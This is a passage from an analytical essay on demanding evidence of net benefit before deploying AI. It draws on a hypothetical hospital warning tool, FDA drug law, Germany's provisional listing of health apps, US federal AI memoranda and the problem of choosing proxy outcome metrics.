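Papakonstantinou and colleagues hold that a merely neutral upside can't justify deploying a technology with documented risks. They spend only a few lines on this, but the reasoning seems to have three premises:

1. Deploying an AI system imposes risk on people.
2. Anyone who imposes risk on people needs a gain that makes up for it.
3. Nobody is entitled to presume that the gain exists.

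If these are all true, anyone who wants to justify a deployment has to show a sufficient gain. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the deployment to be "markedly beneficial". Strictly, any benefit left after subtracting the harms would be enough. "Markedly" is best read as a margin for error, because a tool that appears to prevent 2 events in 10,000 may actually be causing a few.

#### Does deployment impose risk?

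The claim that deployment imposes risk isn't enough to justify demanding proof of benefit, since almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. *Risk Ethics* notes that common moral intuition forbids driving in a way that carries a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but permits it when the chance is 1 in 1 billion. Similarly, a program that recommends songs might conceivably distract a driver, but nobody would ask its maker for proof of benefit. The argument therefore needs a threshold. Papakonstantinou and colleagues in effect supply one by confining their demand to high-stakes settings, but they don't say where those begin. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers' attempts to say which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, have produced only sketches. A scheme would have to set a threshold and defend it, though a tool that can cause 50 serious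 events per 10,000 patients would exceed any plausible one.

Adults can also choose to take a risk, and then nobody has imposed it on them. People pay for horoscopes and for vitamins they don't need, and it would be odd to allow that but deny them a chatbot until someone had proved its value. Fourie connects this to what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, the absence of interference. Fourie finds the same idea in OpenAI's policy proposals of January 2025, where the company defends the freedom of developers and users to direct its tools "as they see fit".

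This is a good objection to a law that bans every unproven product, but a poor one to a standard for verifiers. A verifier who reports that there is no evidence a chatbot helps anyone doesn't stop people from buying it. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Fourie adds that real freedom also requires enabling conditions, and knowing whether a product works is plausibly one of them. In any case, people can consent only to risks they will bear themselves. The hospital's patients didn't choose the warning tool, and most will never hear of it.

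#### Does imposed risk need a gain?

Few people would defend imposing a serious risk on others for no benefit, but the benefit of a new technology may become apparent only after people have used it for a while. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for flexible, "management-based" regulation of AI that leaves room to explore, which they compare to walking a dog on a leash. Strictly requiring developers to show a benefit in advance would prevent that exploration.

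The premise can allow for exploration if knowledge counts as part of the gain. A hospital that tries the tool on two wards and records how the patients fare may learn something that helps later patients. If nobody keeps those records, the trial yields no knowledge to weigh against the risk. Coglianese and Crum insist that the leash protects others only while a human keeps a firm grip on it. That person needs information about outcomes to know when to intervene.

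#### Why not presume the gain?

One could reply to the demand for evidence that a sale is itself evidence that a tool does some good, because buyers already judge benefit. A hospital, for example, spends its own money, employs experts, and can cancel the contract if the tool disappoints.

The reply assumes that buyers can tell good products from bad. Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt this, and compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones discount every seller's claims. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture capitalists agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors rather than hospitals, but its respondents judge companies for a living.

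Even an expert buyer may judge an AI by its value to the buyer rather than to patients. Lehner and Yeo use their cancer example to calculate what the AI is worth to the medical practice that decides whether to use it. They assume that a review will expose 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI, which may bring lawsuits, but only 1% of the cancers found because of it. Counting only the value of correct and incorrect diagnoses, the practice's score rises from 0.18 to 0.40 with the AI. Including the blame and credit that attach to using AI lowers that score to about 0.15, so the practice would be wise to refuse an AI that finds 15 more cancers per 1,000 patients. With different numbers, a buyer might accept a tool that saves it money and does patients no good, so a purchase shows only that the buyer expects to gain.

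*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives a method for spotting such cases. The analyst sorts the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. An adult who buys a running app for herself has all three roles. At the hospital, managers make the decision, while patients bear the risk and may not benefit.

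Good test results don't justify presuming that an AI tool is beneficial, since a tool can flag the right patients without preventing any events. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that regulators count a benefit that depends on an AI system's inference only to the extent that somebody has substantiated the inference. Aviation has a comparable rule about approvals. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), its standard for software tools treats an approval as invalid by default when circumstances change, and the company has to argue that it still holds. By contrast, people who deploy AI usually assume that it is working well until something goes wrong.

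#### Systems with no single use

General-purpose models are a harder case, because it isn't clear what benefit their developers would have to show. People use the same model to draft wills, write code and ease loneliness. Each use has its own comparator (a lawyer, a programmer, perhaps a friend), and no one knows all the uses in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most standards for AI risk predate such systems and were meant for narrow ones.

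The demand for evidence of net benefit should apply to particular uses of a model. A hospital that builds its warning tool on a general-purpose model has a definite purpose, patient group and comparator, so the demand applies to it in full. The model's developer could not realistically give a single figure for net benefit, but it could report results for the most common uses. Evidence about particular uses doesn't cover harms that come from releasing the model at all. If criminals use the model to write fraudulent emails, good results at the hospital don't protect the victims, and no deployer is responsible for weighing the model's benefits against the fraud. For harms of that kind, evidence about safeguards may be the best a verifier can offer, and the verifier should not present it as evidence of benefit.

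#### The cost of waiting

The objection with the most force accepts all three premises and points out that delay also costs lives. Lehner and Yeo describe what happened to Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. A report in September 2023 found that its cars had 94% fewer accidents in which the taxi was at fault than human-driven taxis offering a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permit, and the cars disappeared from the roads everywhere. If the safety figures were right, people have since been hurt in accidents that the taxis would have avoided. (Lehner and Yeo leave out that the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which is a good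 reason to suspend a permit whatever the averages show.)

How much benefit a hospital loses by waiting for proof depends on how likely the product is to work. Suppose the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and thinks it equally likely that the tool, with its safeguards, averts 40 events a year or 6. Using it prevents a net 30 events a year in the good case and adds a net 4 in the bad one, so on average it prevents 13. Over five years, a hospital that uses the tool for every patient and never checks whether it works can expect to prevent 65 events. A hospital that uses it for half its patients in the first year, learns which case it is in, and then either uses it for everyone or stops can expect to prevent 66.5. Checking therefore prevents only 1.5 more events, which hardly justifies the effort, while a hospital that waits for others to prove the benefit misses the chance to prevent an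 expected 13 events each year.

Now suppose the good case has only a 1 in 10 chance. The hospital that never checks can expect to add 3 events over five years, while the one that checks can expect to prevent about 12. Requiring evidence is therefore most valuable where most products fail, and it sacrifices the most benefit where most of them work. The example overstates the value of checking, because with events this rare a hospital would need more than a year of data to tell whether the tool helps. Still, it suggests that a scheme shouldn't require proof before anyone uses a promising tool, and can instead allow limited use on condition that the hospital measures the results.

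### When gains and harms fall on different people

A positive average can hide harm to one group. The version of the tool that averts 40 events and causes 10 brings the hospital's total down to 170. Suppose all 10 extra events happen on a geriatric ward with 1,000 patients, where nurses keep leaving to answer alarms elsewhere. Events on that ward rise from 20 to 30, so those patients' risk rises by half. Among the other 9,000 patients, events fall from 180 to 140.

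Sometimes the hospital can keep the geriatric nurses on their own ward without losing the benefit elsewhere. The total then falls to 160 and nobody objects, so breaking the result down by ward is useful even to someone who cares only about the total.

If the hospital can't prevent the 40 events without taking nurses from the geriatric ward, it has to decide whether it is acceptable to put some patients at extra risk for the sake of others. It can't decide this by calculating net benefit, which is the same whoever the 10 patients are. A patient on the geriatric ward could reasonably object that preventing 40 events elsewhere doesn't compensate her.

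The ICRP handles the problem by adding a third principle to justification and optimisation. It recommends limits on the dose that any one person should receive from planned exposure, and these apply however large the benefit to society. Medical patients are exempt. *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (ICRP, 2007) explains that limits would often do them more harm than good. The exception makes sense because the patient who receives the dose normally also benefits from the scan, so her gains and losses can be added up without treating one person as a means to another's health.

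A similar rule would suit AI. A verifier can reasonably report the net result when the same people bear the risks and get the benefits. Otherwise, the verifier should report the results for each group, and whoever sets the standard should say beforehand how much extra risk any group may bear.

Breaking results down by group still doesn't show the effect on each individual. Sawant and Stensrud illustrate this with an invented example about tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the others keep a dormant infection. With strong antibiotics, nobody dies, half are cured with some side effects, and half develop a highly drug-resistant infection. On a scale from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, both options average 3.5, so the net benefit is zero. Yet the antibiotics leave between a third and a half of the patients worse off. A trial can't show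 exactly how many, or which ones, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Sawant and Stensrud show that choosing whichever option leaves the fewest people worse off can rank treatments in a circle. Their example adds weak antibiotics, which cure one patient in six without side effects and leave the rest with a moderately resistant infection. By a count of winners and losers, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. This circularity is a good reason to keep the average as the measure of net benefit and to protect groups with separate limits.

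### Small chances of catastrophe

In principle, a small chance of catastrophe can be counted alongside a system's other expected benefits and harms. Imagine an AI system that saves 1,000 lives a year and has some small chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. If that chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is 80 lives a year and the system looks worthwhile. If it is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives a year and the system looks far more harmful than beneficial. Whether the system is worth using therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

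Testing alone can't practically show that a system's failure rate is extremely low. If a system has run n times without failing, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, provided the runs resemble real use. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion runs without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that engineers of critical systems often need confidence at that level, and get it by combining tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. The two consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, and would rather surround the AI with simpler components that can stop it. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further, arguing that some AI technologies pose deep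 uncertainties more than risks, meaning that the probabilities and impacts involved can't be calculated.

Experts can produce an estimate anyway, but the chance that they are mistaken may matter more than the estimate, as Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Suppose a team calculates the chance of disaster as 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the team's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Improving the calculation hardly helps unless it also makes a serious error less likely.

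Catastrophes also rule out the usual remedies. If the warning tool harms patients, the hospital can switch it off, compensate the families and do better next year. Bloomfield and Rushby call such recovery resilience, and say that it doesn't directly apply to irreversible failures, although early warnings and near misses can still prompt people to impose controls in time. Most people at risk from a global catastrophe would also have had no say in the deployment, and many would not have benefited from it.

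A verifier therefore shouldn't offset a possible catastrophe against everyday benefits. It should treat the risk as a separate condition, like a dose limit, that the developer has to meet however useful the system is. Assurance in critical industries already works this way, since Bloomfield and Rushby define it as justified confidence that certain harms will be very rare, regardless of how useful the product is. The condition is still hard to verify, but a developer who can't show that the risk is below the limit can't compensate with evidence of satisfied customers.

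A limit of this kind can't be absolute, because refusing a system may also carry a catastrophic risk. If an AI system might detect the next pandemic weeks earlier, leaving it switched off has a small, unmeasured chance of leading to millions of deaths. Whoever sets the limit would have to compare that chance with the similarly small, unmeasured chance that using the system causes a catastrophe, counting as a benefit only the catastrophe it might prevent.

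## Where proof of benefit is already required

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that their products have some benefit. Clinics that use radiation and makers of German health apps must meet similar requirements, and for four months US federal agencies had to meet one when they used high-stakes AI. The rules differ in what counts as proof and whether anyone may use a product before the proof exists.

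### Drugs in the United States

Until 1962, a 1938 law allowed the FDA, the federal drug regulator, to judge a new drug only on its safety. The FDA therefore let Hynson sell a drug called Lutrexin, even though it had told the company that its studies were not controlled well enough to justify its claims.

*Public Law 87-781* (1962) added a requirement to prove that a drug is effective. A company now needs "substantial evidence", which means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. A controlled study needs a comparator, often a placebo. The evidence must support the use on the label, so showing that a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't entitle its maker to market it for migraine. But the company chooses what to claim, and it usually doesn't have to show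 that its drug is better than those already on sale. A hospital would want to know how its warning tool compares with ordinary care rather than a placebo, since ordinary care is its alternative.

The FDA has generally expected two such trials, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FDA Guidance Confirms That Multiple Roads Lead to Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2023). Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a trial by luck. If companies test 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 will pass a single trial. The chance of passing two is 1 in 1,600, so on average fewer than one will pass both. (A second trial is no protection against a flaw that both trials share, such as a badly chosen measure.)

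Congress made the standard more flexible in 1997. The FDA's 2026 revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, explains how a company can rely on one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA's reasons for allowing this include a better understanding of biological processes. Developers can seldom explain in comparable detail why a machine-learning system works, so a single trial would leave more doubt about an AI tool than about a drug whose mechanism is well understood.

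The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale. A federal court in Delaware explained in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) that the government can withdraw an approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if new and old information together show a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. The government doesn't have to prove that the drug is useless. The FDA had expert panels review the older drugs, and when the panel on Lutrexin found Hynson's evidence insufficient, the FDA gave notice that it intended to withdraw approval.

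### What the drug rule cost

Trials are slow and expensive. A 1985 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. Development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. The number of new chemical entities, drugs based on a single compound never sold before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

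In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) compared the benefits patients lost when the protection kept effective drugs off the market with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He estimated consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and supplemented the estimate with expert evaluations of the drugs. The lost benefits were much larger, and the net effect was like a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

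The timing suggests that the law caused the fall, because the annual average had risen from 39 to 44 before it dropped to 17. But thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had just made doctors and companies more cautious, and might have slowed them down under any law. Economists later tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by using the British drug industry as a control. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, concluded that regulation was a major factor in the rising costs and risks of developing drugs. They also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, a cost that Peltzman's tax doesn't obviously include.

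The missing drugs are harder to value. Consumer surplus depends on what buyers are willing to pay, which is a poor guide when they can't tell whether a drug works. Congress passed the law because it thought buyers often couldn't tell. The expert evaluations help here, but experts can only rate drugs that exist.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper by the economist Casey Mulligan, adds two recent cases. After 2017, lower regulatory barriers to manufacturing generic drugs brought more companies into the market, and prices fell. In 2020, accelerated approval of vaccines brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the economy. Both cases are good evidence that delay is harmful, but much weaker evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness, because generics copy drugs that have already been shown to work, and the covid vaccines went through randomised trials with tens of thousands of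 participants before the FDA authorised them.

Peltzman's exact figure is doubtful, but the concern behind it is sound and probably more serious for AI. A drug's molecule doesn't change, so a company can recover the cost of eight years of trials over decades of sales. But the language model behind a warning tool may change six times during a one-year trial.

### Health apps in Germany

German lawmakers tried to avoid the delay by letting insurers pay for some products before anyone had proved they work. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe digital health applications (DiGA, from the German name), which are apps and browser programs for patients with conditions such as depression, migraine or obesity. They need not use AI.

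A federal agency, BfArM, has three months to examine each app's data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and to decide whether its maker has shown a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients. A low-risk app without that proof can get a provisional listing while its maker runs a study comparing patients who use it with patients who don't. The maker has 12 months, or 24 at most, to provide the proof. If it is still missing after that, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. Makers of higher-risk apps must have the proof from the start.

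By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to the latest annual report to parliament from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers.

| Route | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent listing from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later confirmed | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trials had ended, 34 passed and 16 failed. One in five of those that passed did so only with restrictions on their original scope. Seven of the removals came in 2025, the most in any year.

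A removed app may still have helped people, since its maker may have recruited too few patients to detect a small effect or run out of money. The 50 apps are also not a random sample of health software, because their makers had expected to pass. Still, the figures give a rough estimate of how often a promising product turns out to work, which mattered at the hospital. If about two in three succeed, early use combined with measurement looks better than making every patient wait. The measurement is necessary because BfArM had found all 16 failures acceptable enough to list.

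The proof seems fairly strong. According to SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), the makers of all permanently listed apps had submitted randomised controlled trials. SVDGV represents manufacturers, so it has an interest in making this claim, but outsiders can check it.

The insurers want to abolish provisional listing. A maker sets its own price for the first year, and this averages €544, compared with €227 for the prices that insurers later negotiate. Insurers paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for apps that BfArM later removed, and they have no legal right to a refund. They can reclaim their payments for such apps for the thirteenth month onward, but more than €25 million of these claims is at risk, partly because makers have become insolvent. Even if the insurers recover none of it, the two sums total about €33 million, or 8% of the roughly €400 million they have spent on DiGA.

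That seems an acceptable amount to spend on finding out which apps work, though it doesn't count the time patients spent on apps that did nothing for them. The insurers' complaint is more convincing as an argument against letting makers set the price, and the insurers suggest applying negotiated prices from the first day. BVMed, an industry association, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wants to discuss whether some of the requirements are opaque or very high.

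The deadline has been hard to enforce. BfArM listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of a positive effect. The maker obtained a court order restoring the provisional listing, and insurers kept paying €690 per prescription. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, but the app stayed on the list until a higher court's decision removed it in January 2026, after the period the figures cover. Some makers have also advertised provisional apps as having "clinically confirmed effectiveness", so patients may not know they are taking part in a test.

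Germany is now adding measurement after approval. Under a draft regulation of 2025, manufacturers would regularly send BfArM data on how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they say they feel. The first data are due in April 2027. Part of the price is supposed to depend on results. Insurers and manufacturers both call the plan bureaucracy that will produce no useful knowledge. Their criticism of the data is fair, because the data include no comparator.

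### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

The hospital's tool might never face a test like these in the United States, because most medical devices that use AI reach the market by another route. The company shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

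Relying on equivalence to a predicate is reasonable when somebody has shown that the predicate works. A new thermometer, for example, doesn't need its own trial. But if no one compared the first warning tool with ordinary care, a second tool that matches it is equally unproven, and so is a third that matches the second.

Small losses can also build up along the chain. Suppose a regulator starts with the version of the hospital's tool that averts 40 events per 10,000 patients and causes 10, and accepts each new version if it averts at least 90% as many events as the one before. In the worst case, the second version averts 36, the sixth about 24, and the fifteenth about 9, which is fewer than the tool causes. At one update every two months, this takes 28 months, even though every update meets the regulator's standard. To stop the losses from accumulating, the regulator can compare each new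 version with the one that was tested against ordinary care.

### Radiation and the order of the questions

In radiation protection, someone has to show that a practice does more good than harm (justification) before the clinic works on lowering its doses (optimisation). The ICRP applies justification to medicine at three levels. At the first, it takes for granted that medical radiation as a whole does more good than harm. At the second, health authorities and professional bodies judge whether a particular procedure suits a particular purpose, such as a chest X-ray for patients with certain symptoms. At the third, the doctor decides whether the individual patient needs the procedure.

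The level of the procedure is the most useful one for AI. Agreeing that AI does good in medicine overall doesn't justify using a particular tool on particular wards, just as agreeing that X-rays are useful doesn't justify every scan.

The order matters because optimisation assumes the practice should go ahead. In the mid-20th century, shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how well their shoes fitted. Engineers could have made the machines safer each year by adding shielding and shortening exposures. But a shop assistant could check the fit by pressing on the toe of the shoe, so any dose was too high. Similarly, when the hospital's tool averted only 6 events, safeguards made it less harmful but still not worth using.

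Work on safeguards also makes a tool harder to abandon. After a hospital has spent a year reducing false alarms, its managers will be reluctant to hear that the tool was never worth having. If they ask about benefit first, they can drop the tool before doing that work.

However, justifying a practice requires some idea of how far optimisation could reduce its harm. The tool that averts 40 events fails the test if it causes 50 without safeguards, but passes easily if safeguards cut that to 10. A hospital that judged only the version without safeguards would reject a useful tool. The first decision should therefore assume the safeguards the developer can realistically provide, and the hospital should revisit it when it knows how well they work. Radiation authorities likewise reconsider existing practices when new evidence or better alternatives appear.

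Radiation protection has no fixed standard of proof. Experts often use their judgement to decide whether a procedure does more good than harm, and the principle itself does not require a trial.

### AI in US federal agencies

The US government has applied the idea directly to AI. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, to agencies that use AI affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, get an extension or waiver, or stop using the AI. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its stricter rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or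 actions with significant effects on rights or safety.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | The agency documents it, and realistic tests should show that the AI will achieve it | The agency documents it in comparison with existing processes |
| Benefit against risk | The agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | The agency documents both, but no rule says which must be greater |
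| Independent review | An office in the agency with no direct part in development checks that benefits outweigh risks | A reviewer in the agency with no part in development notes concerns and gaps |
| Review after launch | At least yearly and after significant modifications, with new realistic tests | On a schedule the agency sets, and after significant modifications |
| Stopping use | When benefits don't outweigh risks, tests don't show the benefits, or risks stay unacceptable | When the agency hasn't followed the required practices or can't properly reduce the risk |

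The newer memorandum is clearer about what AI should be compared with. The older one required agencies to show that AI was better suited to a task than the alternatives only where they couldn't quantify the benefit. But the newer one dropped the test that gave the comparison consequences. An agency can now record that its AI is barely better than the old process, collect the reviewer's comments and a signature from the official who accepts the risk, and keep using it. The agency must stop using an AI that is too risky or poorly documented, but it has no clear duty to stop using one that has no benefit.

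Nobody can say how well the stricter rule would have worked, because it applied for only four months and the budget office could grant extensions of up to a year. In both versions, the reviewers also worked for the agency that wanted the project, though they were not involved in it.

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, and by then the main dispute was over which uses it covered. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to make high-impact uses comply or stop them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had listed about 3,600 uses of AI and labelled 12% of them high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. GovExec (2026) puts the number of high-impact uses at 445. Agencies had decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that uses in their categories are.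 Around the deadline, some agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their uses.

Many of these decisions depended on the words "principal basis". In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without undergoing any of the required checks.

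The hospital example supports Anex-Ries's position. The warning tool changes which patients the nurse visits first, which prevents some events and causes others, and she can't independently review a patient she has no reason to visit. Yet on OPM's reasoning, one could argue that the tool isn't the principal basis for anyone's care because it makes no decisions. A rule about benefit should apply wherever a system can change outcomes, whoever makes the final decision.

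Compliance has been patchy even for the uses that agencies label. The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated inventory months after the deadline, according to FedScoop (2026). *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

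### Rules for systems that keep changing

These regimes share several features, though none has all of them in a strong form. Some suit AI as they stand, while others are designed for products that don't change.

| Feature | A working example | Fit with AI that changes every few months |
|---|---|---|
| Named use | The label on a drug | Good, because the use can stay fixed while the software changes |
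| Comparator | Patients who don't use the health app | Good, if every version is judged against care without the tool |
| Evidence threshold | Two controlled trials of a drug | Poor, if each version needs its own trials |
| Provisional approval | The 12 to 24 months for a health app | Good, if updates don't restart the clock |
| Withdrawal | Loss of a drug's approval for lack of evidence | Good, but slow if each case needs a hearing |

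A scheme could deal with the evidence threshold by requiring the developer to run one proper trial of the warning service against ordinary care. Each update would then have to pass smaller tests against the version in the trial, for instance on whether it flags the same patients and raises no more false alarms. American law has allowed something similar for medical devices since 2022. A company can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and updates within the plan need no new clearance.

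Small tests are not enough when an update changes how people use the system. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as one that "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading, including changes in where and why an agency uses the system. The definition is meant for reassessments rather than trials, but it is useful here. A new model that doubles the number of warnings would qualify. If every update qualifies, the developer is changing the product too fast for anyone to know whether it does good. The hospital can then insist on keeping one version until the trial is over, or accept that the tool remains unproven.

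Provisional approval needs a deadline tied to what the AI is used for, rather than to a particular version. Otherwise a developer could release an update in the twenty-third month, call it a new product and begin another two years on trial. M-25-21 exempts pilot projects from most of its requirements if they are "of limited scale and duration", but sets no maximum for either, so a pilot could gradually become ordinary use. The German scheme's rules set a firm limit, but sinCephalea still stayed on trial for more than three years.

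That case also suggests that approval should expire automatically at the deadline, and that an appeal should not restore it until the developer produces new evidence. Hospitals would need a plan for switching the tool off safely, since their nurses may rely on it by then. The developer should also bear some of the cost of failure, because it has little reason to finish the trial if it is paid in full during it and keeps the money whatever the result. Paying a low provisional price, with a third party holding the rest until the results are known, would protect the buyer even if the developer went bankrupt.

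## How to choose an outcome metric

Germany gives the makers of health apps a deadline for proving a benefit, which is useful only if everyone knows what would count as proof. The hospital also needs to decide what would count as proof of benefit for its warning tool. The developer would probably like to count warnings, which are plentiful and available at once. Patients care more about cardiac arrests, but these are so rare that a reliable count could take a year or longer.

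### Five tests for a metric

A metric should pass five tests before anyone relies on it:

1. It represents the outcome in the claim.
2. It matters to the people affected.
3. Different people who measure it get the same answer.
4. It changes soon enough to inform the decision.
5. It stays informative after someone starts rewarding the developer for improving it.

Researchers call the first property construct validity. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish it from accuracy using the example of a hiring system that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. An employer might take a short predicted stay as a sign of low diligence, but people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers, so the system may predict departures accurately without measuring diligence. At the hospital, the share of warnings that nurses answer is a valid measure of whether they follow instructions, but not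 of whether patients do better.

A valid metric may still be unimportant to patients. For example, an AI tool may shorten hospital stays, but a patient who goes home a day early and collapses there hasn't benefited.

A metric can be unreliable even when it sounds clear. Two doctors who read the same record may disagree about whether an unplanned move to intensive care is a "serious adverse event". If doctors often disagree, a fall from 200 events to 180 may only reflect a change in who read the records.

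Ten-year survival matters a great deal to patients, but by the time anyone could measure it, the developer would have replaced the software many times.

The last test guards against Goodhart's Law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. If the hospital paid the developer for every warning that a nurse answered, the developer could earn more by making warnings easier to dismiss. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review by NIST, the US standards agency. Workshop participants named Goodhart's Law as a major challenge, along with the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching wherever data are easy to find.

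Serious adverse events do well on the first two tests, but they respond slowly because they are rare. This slowness is the main reason people use proxies.

### When to trust a proxy

A proxy metric is a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier or quicker to observe. The hospital might use the time a nurse takes to reach a deteriorating patient. Suppose 400 of last year's 10,000 patients visibly deteriorated, and all 200 adverse events happened among them. Nurses reached 200 of them within ten minutes, and 30% of those patients had an event, compared with 70% of the other 200. The developer promises to get a nurse to every deteriorating patient within ten minutes and predicts 80 fewer events.

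The prediction looks much worse once the hospital separates the patients who had a doctor nearby from those who didn't.

| Patients who had an event | Doctor nearby | No doctor nearby | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse arrived within ten minutes | 45 of 180 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Nurse arrived later | 5 of 20 (25%) | 135 of 180 (75%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Within each column, the nurse's speed makes no difference. Nurses tended to arrive quickly when doctors were also around, and it was the doctors who prevented events. A tool that brings nurses sooner without changing the doctors' availability would prevent no events.

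Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for this kind of mistake. If an analyst leaves a relevant factor out of a regression, the apparent effect of the factor that remains is

apparent effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted factor × how closely the two factors go together).

In this example, the true effect of a late nurse is zero. Having no doctor nearby raises the risk by 50 percentage points. Patients whose nurse came late had no doctor nearby 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the other patients. Half of that 80-point difference is 40 points, which accounts for the whole gap between 30% and 70%.

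Changes in a proxy must predict changes in the outcome under the same kind of intervention as the one being assessed, so correlation between the two isn't enough. Hiring more nurses would also shorten arrival times, and it might well prevent events, because the extra nurses wouldn't have to leave anyone else's bedside. The warning tool gets nurses to one patient sooner by pulling them away from another, so a study of staffing levels is weak evidence of whether the tool prevents events.

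The best evidence for using nurses' arrival times as a proxy would be several trials of similar warning tools that measured both arrival times and the events the tools are meant to prevent. If the tools that sped nurses up the most also prevented the most events, the hospital could provisionally judge the next such tool by arrival times. It should still check events from time to time, because getting nurses there in one minute instead of two, for instance, may not prevent any more of them.

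### Health cost and health need

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), cited by Mukundan and colleagues, described the best-known failure of a proxy in health care. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. In general they do, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore tended to rank Black patients as needing less help.

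A more accurate prediction would not have fixed this. Imagine two patients with equally severe heart failure. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work to see anyone and costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would send the extra nurse to the first patient.

Comparing cost with other records might not have exposed the problem either. Clinic visits and prescriptions would agree with cost, but only because all three depend on a patient's access to care. Mukundan and colleagues warn that indicators may agree because they share a bias. A measure of illness such as blood pressure would be better, if someone also measured it in people who rarely see a doctor.

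Cost is a poor proxy for whether a health programme works, because spending falls both when patients recover and when they give up trying to get an appointment.

### Predicting sepsis

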